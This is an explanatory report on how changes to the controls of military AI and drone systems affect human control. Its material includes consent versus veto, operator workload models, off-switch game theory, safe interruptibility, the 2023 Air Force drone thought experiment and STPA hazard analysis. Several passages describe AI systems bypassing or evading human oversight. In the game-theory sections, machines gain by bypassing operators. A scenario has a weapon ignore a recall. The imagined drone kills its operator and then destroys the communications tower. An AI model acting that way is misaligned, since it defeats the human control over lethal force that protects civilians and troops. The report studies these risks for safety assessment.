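# Altering the controls of military AI systems: risks to human control and how they are assessed

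## What the controls are and how they get altered

Armed forces field drones, missiles and air defence systems that can find and attack targets with little human help. Commanders and operators stay in charge of them through control mechanisms, the technical and organisational means by which people direct, supervise, limit or stop a military system. Examples include an approval button and a rule on how many drones one operator may fly. An alteration is a change to a control mechanism, or to the system or crew around it, that changes what the mechanism achieves. Forces usually have good reasons for alterations, including safety, but an alteration can create a new failure mode (a specific way in which a system or its control can go wrong).

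In a hypothetical drone unit, aircraft patrol an area, identify vehicles with recognition software and send the operator a picture of each possible target. At first, an aircraft strikes only after the operator presses "approve". When enemy vehicles start to escape before the operators can respond, the commander changes the setting so that an aircraft announces a target, waits a short time and strikes unless the operator objects. The aircraft, software and operators stay the same. But a moment's inattention by an operator, which used to prevent a strike and result in a missed target, now lets the strike go ahead, even if the software has mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle.

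### The control mechanisms

The most direct control is approval, where the system waits for a person's yes before each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can step in. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. This approval step comes from settings and procedure, so a force could remove it without changing the airframe.

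Vetoes and aborts are both overrides, commands by which a person stops or replaces what the system is doing. With a veto, the system proceeds by itself unless the person stops it within a limited time. The veto can also be limited to some of the system's decisions. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes the French Crotale air defence system, in which software automates the detection and tracking of targets and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. An abort command comes later, once an attack is under way, and works only while the operator can still communicate with the weapon and steer it. Operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that destroys itself on its target, for most of the flight but gave up control at the final dive.

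A mode switch selects which of these arrangements applies. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that a single munition may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. It therefore matters who is allowed to change the mode and whether the operator can see which mode is active.

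Loss-of-link behaviour is what a system is set to do when it loses contact with its operator, such as return, circle, land or carry on. The Switchblade's guidance could keep chasing a selected target after the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the quadcopters could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. For the drone unit, this setting determines whether the veto still prevents unwanted strikes under jamming. If the aircraft carry on when the link drops, they strike with nobody able to object. Holding fire avoids this but makes them useless in a jammed area.

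Limits on time, area and target type can work without anyone monitoring the aircraft. A commander may confine it to a marked zone for an hour, or to one type of target. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes target-recognition tools now in development that let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", an area within which the weapon may strike. Such limits apply a judgement the commander made earlier, so they are only as good as what the commander knew when setting them.

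Other mechanisms affect the person's ability to judge. The display determines what an operator knows when deciding whether to approve or object. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that when a machine sorts the options first, it can narrow what people consider before they begin their own review. The number of systems per operator limits how much attention each decision can get. Anduril, for example, describes its products as teams of low-cost autonomous systems under a single human operator. Suppliers can also restrict what their products may do, either by contract or in the software. These restrictions lie outside the chain of command, and the operator may never see them. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic entered a dispute over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

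### Consent, veto and full autonomy

Under control by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. Under control by veto, it acts unless a person stops it in time. Under full autonomy, nobody takes part in the individual attack after someone activates the weapon. Officials and campaigners more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) sets out the US Department of Defense's own categories, which match the loop labels only roughly.

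| Arrangement | Loop label | Nearest US category | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by consent | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | No attack |
| Control by veto | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The attack goes ahead |
| Full autonomy | Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon | The attack goes ahead, and no one is placed to stop it |

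The labels describe a person's place in a procedure, which is separate from how much control that person has. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the terms, explains why. One problem is that the choice of label depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. Military cases are no clearer. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take general instructions from its pilot. That pilot could be described as on the loop, although Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

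DiNapoli's more serious objection is that the labels set no minimum quality for human involvement. An operator who studies a target for twenty minutes and one who has two seconds are both in the loop if both must press the button. Bode finds that air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to authorise force. She adds that automation has turned active controllers into passive supervisors, who have too little to do until they suddenly have too much, and that the systems' complexity makes their behaviour hard to follow. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 therefore supports classifying weapons that need only nominal human input after activation as autonomous.

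Descriptions of one product can also conflict. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs the drone's missions in full. Bode notes that before the UN report appeared, STM had advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. Each of these accounts could fit a drone that can switch modes, so how the drone is labelled does not establish how it was used in Libya.

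*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside the weapons debate, offers a more useful definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Control also comes in levels and is relative to who holds it. In the drone unit, the commander's switch may well increase the commander's control, since more of the intended targets get hit, while each operator loses control over the individual strike. Whether a human is in control therefore has no single answer there, and for any alteration it is better to ask whose control changed, over what, and whether that person can still see, decide and act in time.

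### Three standards of human control

Governments and campaigners use competing phrases to describe how much human control is enough. Meaningful human control, the standard that campaigners proposed, requires people to have real and not merely formal influence over the use of force. Most states accept some version of the idea. Bode observes that what counts as sufficient control remains unclear, and she argues that decades of practice with air defence systems and loitering munitions (drones that circle in search of a target) have in effect been setting a low standard. Annett and Giordano offer a more testable standard, which they call meaningful human involvement. It requires a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's outputs, either at the point of decision or earlier, through authority over the design. Allowing the earlier option weakens the standard considerably,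 because someone who shaped the software two years ago could meet it.

US policy uses different words. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged, and the Arms Control Association complained that the revision again left it unexplained. The phrase is deliberately vague. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgement varies with the setting in which the weapon operates, and Just Security reads the standard as not requiring constant control. This flexibility is useful to a force whose policy must cover everything from homing missiles to drone swarms. But the drone unit's commander cannot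 determine from the phrase alone whether the switch from approval to veto was acceptable.

The third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and appears in the experts' working draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). It combines the campaigners' "control" with the American "judgement" and makes the amount required depend on context. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats it as close to meaningful human control and says that the substance matters more than the term. It is doubtful that the substance is the same. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked delegations whether the phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly,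 before the system selects and engages a target. If it does, a commander who approves a mission in the morning may meet the standard for every strike the system carries out that afternoon.

Late in the talks the wording changed to "control and human judgment". Greece accepted this, according to a United Nations transcript, because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed the specific measures attached to the requirement in the July draft as practical guidance. At the final session, Turkey put a much less demanding interpretation on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it understands the phrase to create no new legal standard and to require no constant direct control. Nearly 130 countries then agreed on the experts' text, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*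 (2026) reported. In November, states gave themselves two years to turn it into an instrument whose legal force is still undecided, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Washington and Geneva also define autonomous weapons differently, which affects whether an alteration changes a weapon's classification. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so the drone unit's aircraft change category when the commander turns the switch. In Geneva, the chair recorded that the working description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. By that description, the aircraft would seem to count as autonomous under both settings.

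### Six kinds of alteration

A force can remove a control. The drone unit might drop the abort command to reduce radio traffic, and the operators would be unable to reverse a mistaken approval. Removal can also make a system safer. Kahn cites the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch closely and remains responsible for the aircraft.

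Adding a control is often the cautious choice. Annett and Giordano, for instance, propose compulsory human checkpoints wherever an operation crosses a set threshold of escalation. But every new step uses time and attention. If the drone unit responds to a bad strike by requiring a second officer to confirm each approval, the operator may check less carefully because the officer will check too, and the officer may assume the operator has already checked. Kahn warns that placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce risk, and can add work for people already under stress. Adding a person also does not by itself reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

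When the drone unit moved from approval to veto, its commander changed the default, which is what happens when nobody acts. This kind of change can leave every button where it was. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, urged such a change before a Senate committee, saying that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A new loss-of-link setting also changes a default, because it determines what happens when the operator is cut off.

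Moving the human decision to an earlier stage keeps the approval but lengthens the time between it and the strike. In an example from Just Security, reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the approving commander is responsible for what the swarm hits. The Geneva chair drew a similar distinction, under which a formation that the personnel themselves identified is a specific group of targets, but a class of objects from which the system picks is not.

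An update can alter control without changing the control mechanism. Suppose the drone unit installs new recognition software that makes fewer mistakes overall but makes them on different vehicles. Operators who had learned which pictures to distrust now distrust the wrong ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how developers who keep tuning a model for one theatre can make it worse in others, and they give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Control can also weaken without anyone deciding to change the system, because performance can decline after deployment. They call this drift and warn that operators may be unable to detect it.

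The crew or its workload can also change. The unit may give each operator more aircraft, lengthen shifts, or replace experienced people with recruits who have taken only a short course. An operator with more aircraft has less time for each picture, and one with a queue of pictures is likely to approve them faster and examine them less closely.

Updates and crew changes alter the quality of approvals but leave the control mechanism looking the same. The approval button is in the same place, the manual's description of it is unchanged, and it still works when tested, so inspecting the button won't reveal the difference. Alterations also tend to come together. Once each operator has many aircraft, for example, approvals pile up, and pressure grows to let the system act unless an operator vetoes it.

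### Why forces make these changes, and what evidence exists

The oldest reason for altering the controls is speed. Bode traces the automation of air defence to the 1960s, when militaries concluded that human reactions were too slow against low-flying anti-ship missiles. Militaries also automate because of jamming, since a drone that depends on a radio link for approval fails when the enemy cuts the link. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without any operator. Another reason to automate is that a force can buy cheap drones faster than it can train people to fly them one by one. Safety can be a reason to reduce human control, as when the F/A-18 pilot's hands were taken off the stick, or to increase it by adding approval steps. Political orders are a further reason. Weaver (2026),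 in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that President Trump directed the US military in June 2026 to speed up its adoption of AI. The White House has also told the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09.

Evidence on the effects of such changes comes from several kinds of work. Formal models are used to calculate the effect of an alteration under stated assumptions. Hazard analyses identify possible failures before an accident, and experiments have operators use simulated systems. Accident inquiries and wartime reports cover real events, and the inquiries are usually far more detailed. Official rules specify which changes require a force to repeat testing. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the US directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure.

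Much of the best-documented evidence concerns automation older than today's AI. Bode's findings on air defence are based on the destruction of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and on two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this history is a limited guide. Older weapons like the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, follow simple rules and behave predictably, while systems built on modern machine learning are opaque and can fail abruptly in unfamiliar surroundings. The older cases are therefore more useful for understanding operators than for understanding newer systems. An operator with two seconds to decide is short of time whatever software proposed the target, but may now have to catch new kinds of mistakes.

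## What formal models predict when a control is altered

A formal model reduces an operator and a machine to a few quantities, such as how many targets the operator can check and how many mistakes the operator misses. A modeller can alter one control and hold everything else fixed, which a real unit can't do. The results are exact, but they apply only where the model's assumptions are true.

### From consent to veto

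Suppose the drone unit's software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The operator has time to review 60, rejects 80% of the wrong ones among them and never rejects a right one. If the 60 are representative, they contain 54 right targets and 6 wrong ones, and the operator rejects 4.8 of those 6 on average.

Under consent, the 40 proposals that nobody reviews lapse, so the unit makes 54 right strikes and 1.2 wrong ones. Under veto, those 40 go ahead and add 36 right strikes and 4 wrong ones, for totals of 90 and 5.2. Wrong strikes more than quadruple, although the machine and the operator are unchanged.

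The unit also gains nine right strikes for each additional wrong one. That ratio reflects the software's accuracy, because no person checked the extra strikes. On these numbers, the switch makes sense only if the commander considers a wrong strike less than nine times as bad as a missed target. A commander might take that view if the typical mistake is a missile wasted on a wreck, but probably not if it is a strike on a bus full of passengers.

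A less careful operator makes both arrangements worse:

| Wrong targets caught, among those reviewed | Wrong strikes under consent | Wrong strikes under veto |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 0% | 6 | 10 |

Veto produces 4 more wrong strikes than consent in every row. Suppose the software makes N proposals, a share w of them are wrong, and operators review a share r and catch a share c of the errors they review. Consent then gives N × w × r × (1 − c) wrong strikes, and veto gives N × w × (1 − r × c). The difference is N × w × (1 − r), which does not depend on c. Training operators to catch more errors therefore cannot reduce the number of wrong strikes added by switching from consent to veto. To reduce it, the unit would have to review a larger share of the proposals or get software that makes fewer errors.

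Overload also has a different effect under each setting. If the software proposes 200 targets with the same share of errors and the operator still reviews 60, consent still results in 54 right strikes and 1.2 wrong ones, while veto results in 180 right and 15.2 wrong. A staffing level that was only inefficient under consent can therefore become dangerous after a switch to veto.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewed proposals are a fair sample of all the proposals. If the software can rank its proposals by how doubtful they are, so that all 10 wrong targets fall among the 60 reviewed, veto is clearly better, with 90 right strikes and 2 wrong ones, compared with 50 right and 2 wrong under consent. But if the software is most confident about the targets it gets wrong, an operator who starts with the doubtful ones may never see them, and under veto all 10 wrong strikes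 then go ahead. The calculation also assumes that the operator catches the same share of wrong targets under both settings, which only experiments with operators can check.

### How many systems one operator can supervise

The share of proposals that an operator can review depends on how many aircraft the operator has. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for this number, which they call fan-out. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with the robot.

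Systems per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each aircraft can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can attend to four others during those 60 seconds and so manage five in total. Adding a confirmation step that raises the attention needed to 20 seconds reduces the total to four.

Suppose the commander adds this step under veto but leaves the operator with five aircraft, and every interaction is the review of one proposed target. Each aircraft now needs 20 seconds of attention in every 80, so five need 100. The operator reviews four proposals out of five, and the fifth goes ahead unreviewed. At the 80% catch rate used above, the operator let 2 wrong strikes through before the change, when all 100 proposals were reviewed. Now the operator reviews only 80, and 3.6 wrong strikes get through. Even if the extra step led the operator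 to catch every error among the reviewed targets, 2 wrong strikes would still get through, as many as before. Under consent, the same overload would leave aircraft waiting for an answer.

Even this formula overestimates how many robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person must work out which one needs help and then recall its situation. They think this reorientation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Neglect time also depends partly on the person, since users who distrust a robot step in sooner. If a bad strike leads the drone unit's operators to leave only 40 seconds between checks on each aircraft, and each check takes 20 seconds, capacity falls to three aircraft per operator.

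The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish three kinds. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do with it, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, and while the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They count the first kind as part of interaction time and add the other two to the denominator:

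Systems per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect time, 20 of interaction and 10 of waiting, the operator can handle three aircraft.

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much including waiting times changes the estimated number of aircraft one operator can control. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier of two scenarios, including waiting times cut the estimate by 36% at this level, the smallest cut, and by up to 67% at the others. Most of the waiting occurred because operators failed to notice a problem.

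Another level tested an alteration meant to reduce workload. The computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues built up. Each level had only three participants, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, and Cummings and Mitchell say the small sample limits how far the results generalise. They also present the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person will actually manage. They cite earlier studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, the drone unit's operator could handle three aircraft before the confirmation step was added and only two afterwards.

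Both formulas use average times and assume identical vehicles that work independently. Independence often fails in combat, because a column of vehicles coming into view can trigger several proposals at once. If five aircraft each announce a target at the same moment and allow 30 seconds for a veto, an operator who needs 15 seconds per target can complete two reviews before time runs out, and one who needs 20 seconds can complete only one. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, argue that designers need models that predict how changes to the team and the system alter overall performance, which a single capacity figure cannot do.

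### When a machine has reason to defer

In the cases discussed so far, the machine only produces proposals. AI safety researchers also study machines that calculate the value of their own options, and when such a machine would leave a human control in place. The standard model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain of the value, U, that a planned action would have for that person. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

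A person who judges perfectly allows the action when its value, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative outcome replaced by zero. Without the person, the robot can act, which is worth E[U], or shut down, which is worth zero, so its better option is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between these two quantities, which is never negative and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

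Suppose the value of an action, U, is +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and deferring to an operator who never errs is worth 6. If the operator blocks good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10% it is worth 5, and at 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Any alteration that pushes the error rate above 40%, such as giving the operator much less time to decide, removes the system's reason to defer.

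The threshold also moves when the software changes. If an update raises the robot's confidence that the action is good from 60% to 90%, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so deferring is better only if the operator's error rate is below 10%. In this symmetrical case, the operator's error rate must be lower than the robot's estimate of its own. An overconfident robot will therefore underestimate the value of deferring to its operator, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that such a system will be hard to correct.

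In this model, if the operator approves everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting alone. The machine loses nothing by deferring, but the approval step is useless because it stops no bad actions. If the operator blocks every bad action but also more than two-thirds of the good ones, deferring is worth less than acting alone, which gives the machine a reason to bypass the operator.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

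Incentive to defer = σ² × (responsiveness of the person) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving rises as the action gets better. If the stop is unrelated to how good the action is, responsiveness is zero and only the loss remains. The paper's example is a lightning strike, but for a drone, jamming is a closer comparison. A machine built on this model could have good reason to obey an operator's abort but no reason to value a rule that sends it home whenever the link fails.

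Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who can choose at random between options of similar value, as people may do under time pressure. The machine has to learn from these choices what the person wants. They find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

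Differences in knowledge matter more for weapons. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine can do best by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one, while new code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one. If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

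A drone and its operator are often in this position, since the aircraft can detect the vehicle and the operator knows where friendly troops are. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less often under the best strategy, although the shared payoff never falls. A better display could therefore leave the operator making fewer decisions. The proof establishes that such cases exist but does not estimate how common they are.

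All these versions of deferral become less attractive when waiting has a downside. Garber and colleagues assume that asking has none, and note that earlier work found the original results to depend on this assumption. In the example with U, if the chance that a target escapes reduces the expected payoff of deferring by 1 point, that payoff becomes 5 − 10e, and the tolerable error rate drops from 40% to 30%. If waiting reduces the payoff by more than 4 points, the system does better not to ask, even if the operator never makes a mistake.

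### Objections to modelling a weapon this way

The game applies directly only to a system that plans ahead, represents its own shutdown as a possible event and can prevent it. A weapon with fixed rules does not make the calculation the game describes. For example, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals has no estimate of what its commander values and no option to disable its abort command.

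*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that the danger is nonetheless relevant to weapons. It describes a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall after the situation has calmed down, because the recall conflicts with its objective. On this basis, it criticises the Geneva working draft for overlooking that a weapon might resist a shutdown command. But the white paper presents only a scenario and reports no test of a weapon, so it does not show how likely the failure is. An ordinary fault in the radio link would also cause a unit not to respond to a recall.

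The game also has one person, one machine and a shared goal. On a military abort channel, an enemy may block the command or send a false one. A machine that treats every stop command as evidence of what its commander wants could then learn from the enemy's false commands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the person is the only source of information about the objective. If the machine could learn from other sources, it might gain by disabling the switch, collecting that information and then deciding for itself. A drone's own sensors and data from other aircraft could be such sources.

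The game consists of a single decision, whereas military supervision goes on for hours. Chin and colleagues list interventions at the wrong time and too little time to react among the ways control fails. Neither can occur in the game, because the machine waits as long as necessary. The American requirement for appropriate human judgement also still applies when an operator's error rate passes 40%, so a force cannot use expected value to determine whether it may legally remove the operator.

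The arithmetic is still useful if it describes the commander's choice. A commander who considers dropping an approval step makes the same comparison, weighing the benefit of the operator's corrections against the harm from the operator's mistakes and delays. A force that overloads its operators raises their error rate, and can then cite the higher rate as a reason to remove them.

### Interruptions during training

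Stopping a system that is still learning creates a different problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that a run earns less when someone cuts it short, so the program may learn to avoid whatever leads to interruption. Switching off learning during an interruption can limit the run's total reward. The paper instead proposes moving the interrupted program into a virtual world where it appears to carry on and keeps earning reward.

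Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modelled interruptions mathematically in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their scheme, as restated in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one rule determines when an interruption may start and another determines what the program must do during it. A third element sets the probability that the interruption takes effect. This probability stays below one so that the program gets enough uninterrupted experience, but rises towards one over time so that the program eventually responds reliably. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, "off-policy" methods under such limits learn the same best behaviour as they would without interruptions.

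Learning methods differ in how interruptions affect the values they learn. For example, a simulated drone earns 10 points for completing a northern route and 8 for a southern one, but instructors force it to turn back on half of its northern flights, for 0 points. An on-policy method includes the interruptions when it estimates a route's value, so it values the northern route at 5 and settles on the southern one. An off-policy method such as Q-learning values a choice by the best outcome that could follow from it. It assigns the 0 to turning back and still values the northern route at 10. Q-learning is safely interruptible provided that it explores enough.

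A drawback of keeping interruptions from affecting learning is that the program can't learn from the reasons for them. If the instructors turned the drone back because the northern route passes over a village, a program using the off-policy method learns nothing about the village from being stopped. In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad, while Orseau and Armstrong's approach keeps the stop from influencing what the program learns to prefer. A force that wants the program to learn from the instructors' objection, but not from the stop itself, has to record why they intervened and change the reward accordingly.

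Military training could easily break the conditions of the result. If instructors always abort at the same boundary, the program never encounters what lies beyond it. In a swarm, a central server may learn from all the aircraft together, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* points out that interrupting individual agents may then change the joint behaviour the server learns. The result also concerns only learning, so it doesn't guarantee that a finished weapon will receive an abort command or carry it out. If the software stays fixed in service, aborts don't change it, but they matter again once developers use the flight records to train the next version.

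### The 2023 drone story

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator. Many news outlets reported this as the result of a real simulation, but Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation. In the scenario, the drone had orders to destroy air defence missiles and earned points for each missile site, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused some attacks, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

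The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it illustrates the off-switch game. The imaginary drone is certain about its objective, so it only loses points when the operator refuses. The alteration, a penalty for killing the operator, blocks one way of avoiding refusals but leaves another open.

The story also depends on what the drone may do by default when it receives no message from its operator. Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may fire unless told not to, as under veto, or if it may carry on after losing its link. A force worried about this scenario could remove the incentive by requiring an explicit approval that the drone cannot generate itself, though jamming would then stop the drone's attacks.

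### Quantities that do not stay fixed

In practice, altering one part of a system tends to change the others. Suppose new recognition software cuts wrong proposals from 10 to 5 in every 100, but the remaining errors are the hard ones, which also look convincing to people. The share of errors the operator catches in review then falls from 80% to 40%. If the operator reviews 60 of every 100 proposals, wrong strikes under consent rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Under veto they fall from 5.2 to 3.8, because the 40 proposals that nobody reviews now contain fewer errors. A test of the software alone would show an improvement in both cases.

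The enemy can change these quantities deliberately. If it puts out 50 decoys that the software classifies as vehicles, the unit receives 150 proposals, of which 60 are wrong. The operator still has time for only 60 reviews, which now cover 36 right targets and 24 wrong ones. Under consent, the unit makes 36 right strikes and 4.8 wrong ones. Under veto, it makes 90 right strikes and 40.8 wrong ones, and most of the wrong strikes waste munitions on decoys. The commander chose veto when it added nine right strikes for each additional wrong one. With the decoys, it adds 54 right strikes and 36 wrong ones, or three for every two.

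## Hazard analysis and control scores

A formal model can only show how an alteration affects the quantities the modeller included. Hazard analysis, the search for possible harm before an accident, can reveal effects the modeller left out. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method best suited to changes in control, because analysts use it to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based STPA on a general model of how control works.

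### The control loop

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes control as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback on what the process is doing. The controller chooses its commands using an internal picture of the process, which the handbook calls a process model, or a mental model if the controller is a person.

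A controller with sound rules can still issue a harmful command if its process model, its picture of the system it controls, is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors gave a false touchdown signal, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) traces the crash through the control loop, from the false feedback to the wrong process model to the unsafe command. The engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

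A military unit has several control loops, stacked in what Leveson and Thomas call a control structure. The commander directs the operator, the operator directs the aircraft's flight computer, and the flight computer steers the aircraft. In a diagram of this structure, an arrow from one level to the next means only that a command can be sent. The command may arrive late or not at all, and the level below may not carry it out.

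Leveson uses the term "asynchronous evolution" to mean a change in one part of a control structure that the other parts do not follow. For example, after the drone unit's recognition update, the operators still distrusted the pictures that the old software used to get wrong. The changed part may work as intended and still cause harm, because the people and machines around it are adapted to the old version. The same mismatch can occur when a part wears out while everyone else still relies on it, and it appears in several military accidents.

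### An STPA of one changed setting

Suppose the drone unit has gone back to control by consent. After an operator approves a target, the aircraft takes about 90 seconds to reach it, while the operator watches the video and can abort. An aircraft that loses its link flies home. Enemy vehicles then start carrying jammers, and aircraft keep turning back just before impact. The commander changes the loss-of-link behaviour so that an aircraft continues any attack an operator has already approved. The approval step, the abort button and the recognition software stay the same.

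An STPA begins with the losses that the people responsible will not accept. For this unit, they are:

- L-1: death or injury of civilians or friendly troops
- L-2: failure of the mission, for example because enemy vehicles get through
- L-3: loss of an aircraft for no military gain

The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten. They also advise against naming components or using the word "unsafe", which would leave the actual danger undefined. Three hazards are enough here:

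- H-1: an aircraft strikes something that is not a valid target at the moment of impact (L-1, L-3)
- H-2: an aircraft attacks outside the area or time the commander has authorised (L-1, L-3)
- H-3: the unit fails to attack a valid target within its reach (L-2)

A jammed radio is a possible cause of a hazard, so it belongs in a later step, not on this list. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint the system must satisfy. For H-1, the constraint is that an aircraft must strike only targets that are valid at the moment of impact. An approval given 90 seconds earlier cannot guarantee that, so the unit also depends on what happens between approval and strike.

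The second step is to draw the control structure. The commander sets the area, the time limit and the loss-of-link behaviour, and receives reports. The operator sends approvals and aborts, and receives video and link status. Jamming cuts communication between operator and aircraft in both directions, so the operator can neither see the target nor send a command. The flight computer then issues its own command, as set for loss of link. That command has changed from "return" to "continue", so a lost link now has the same effect as a second approval instead of an abort.

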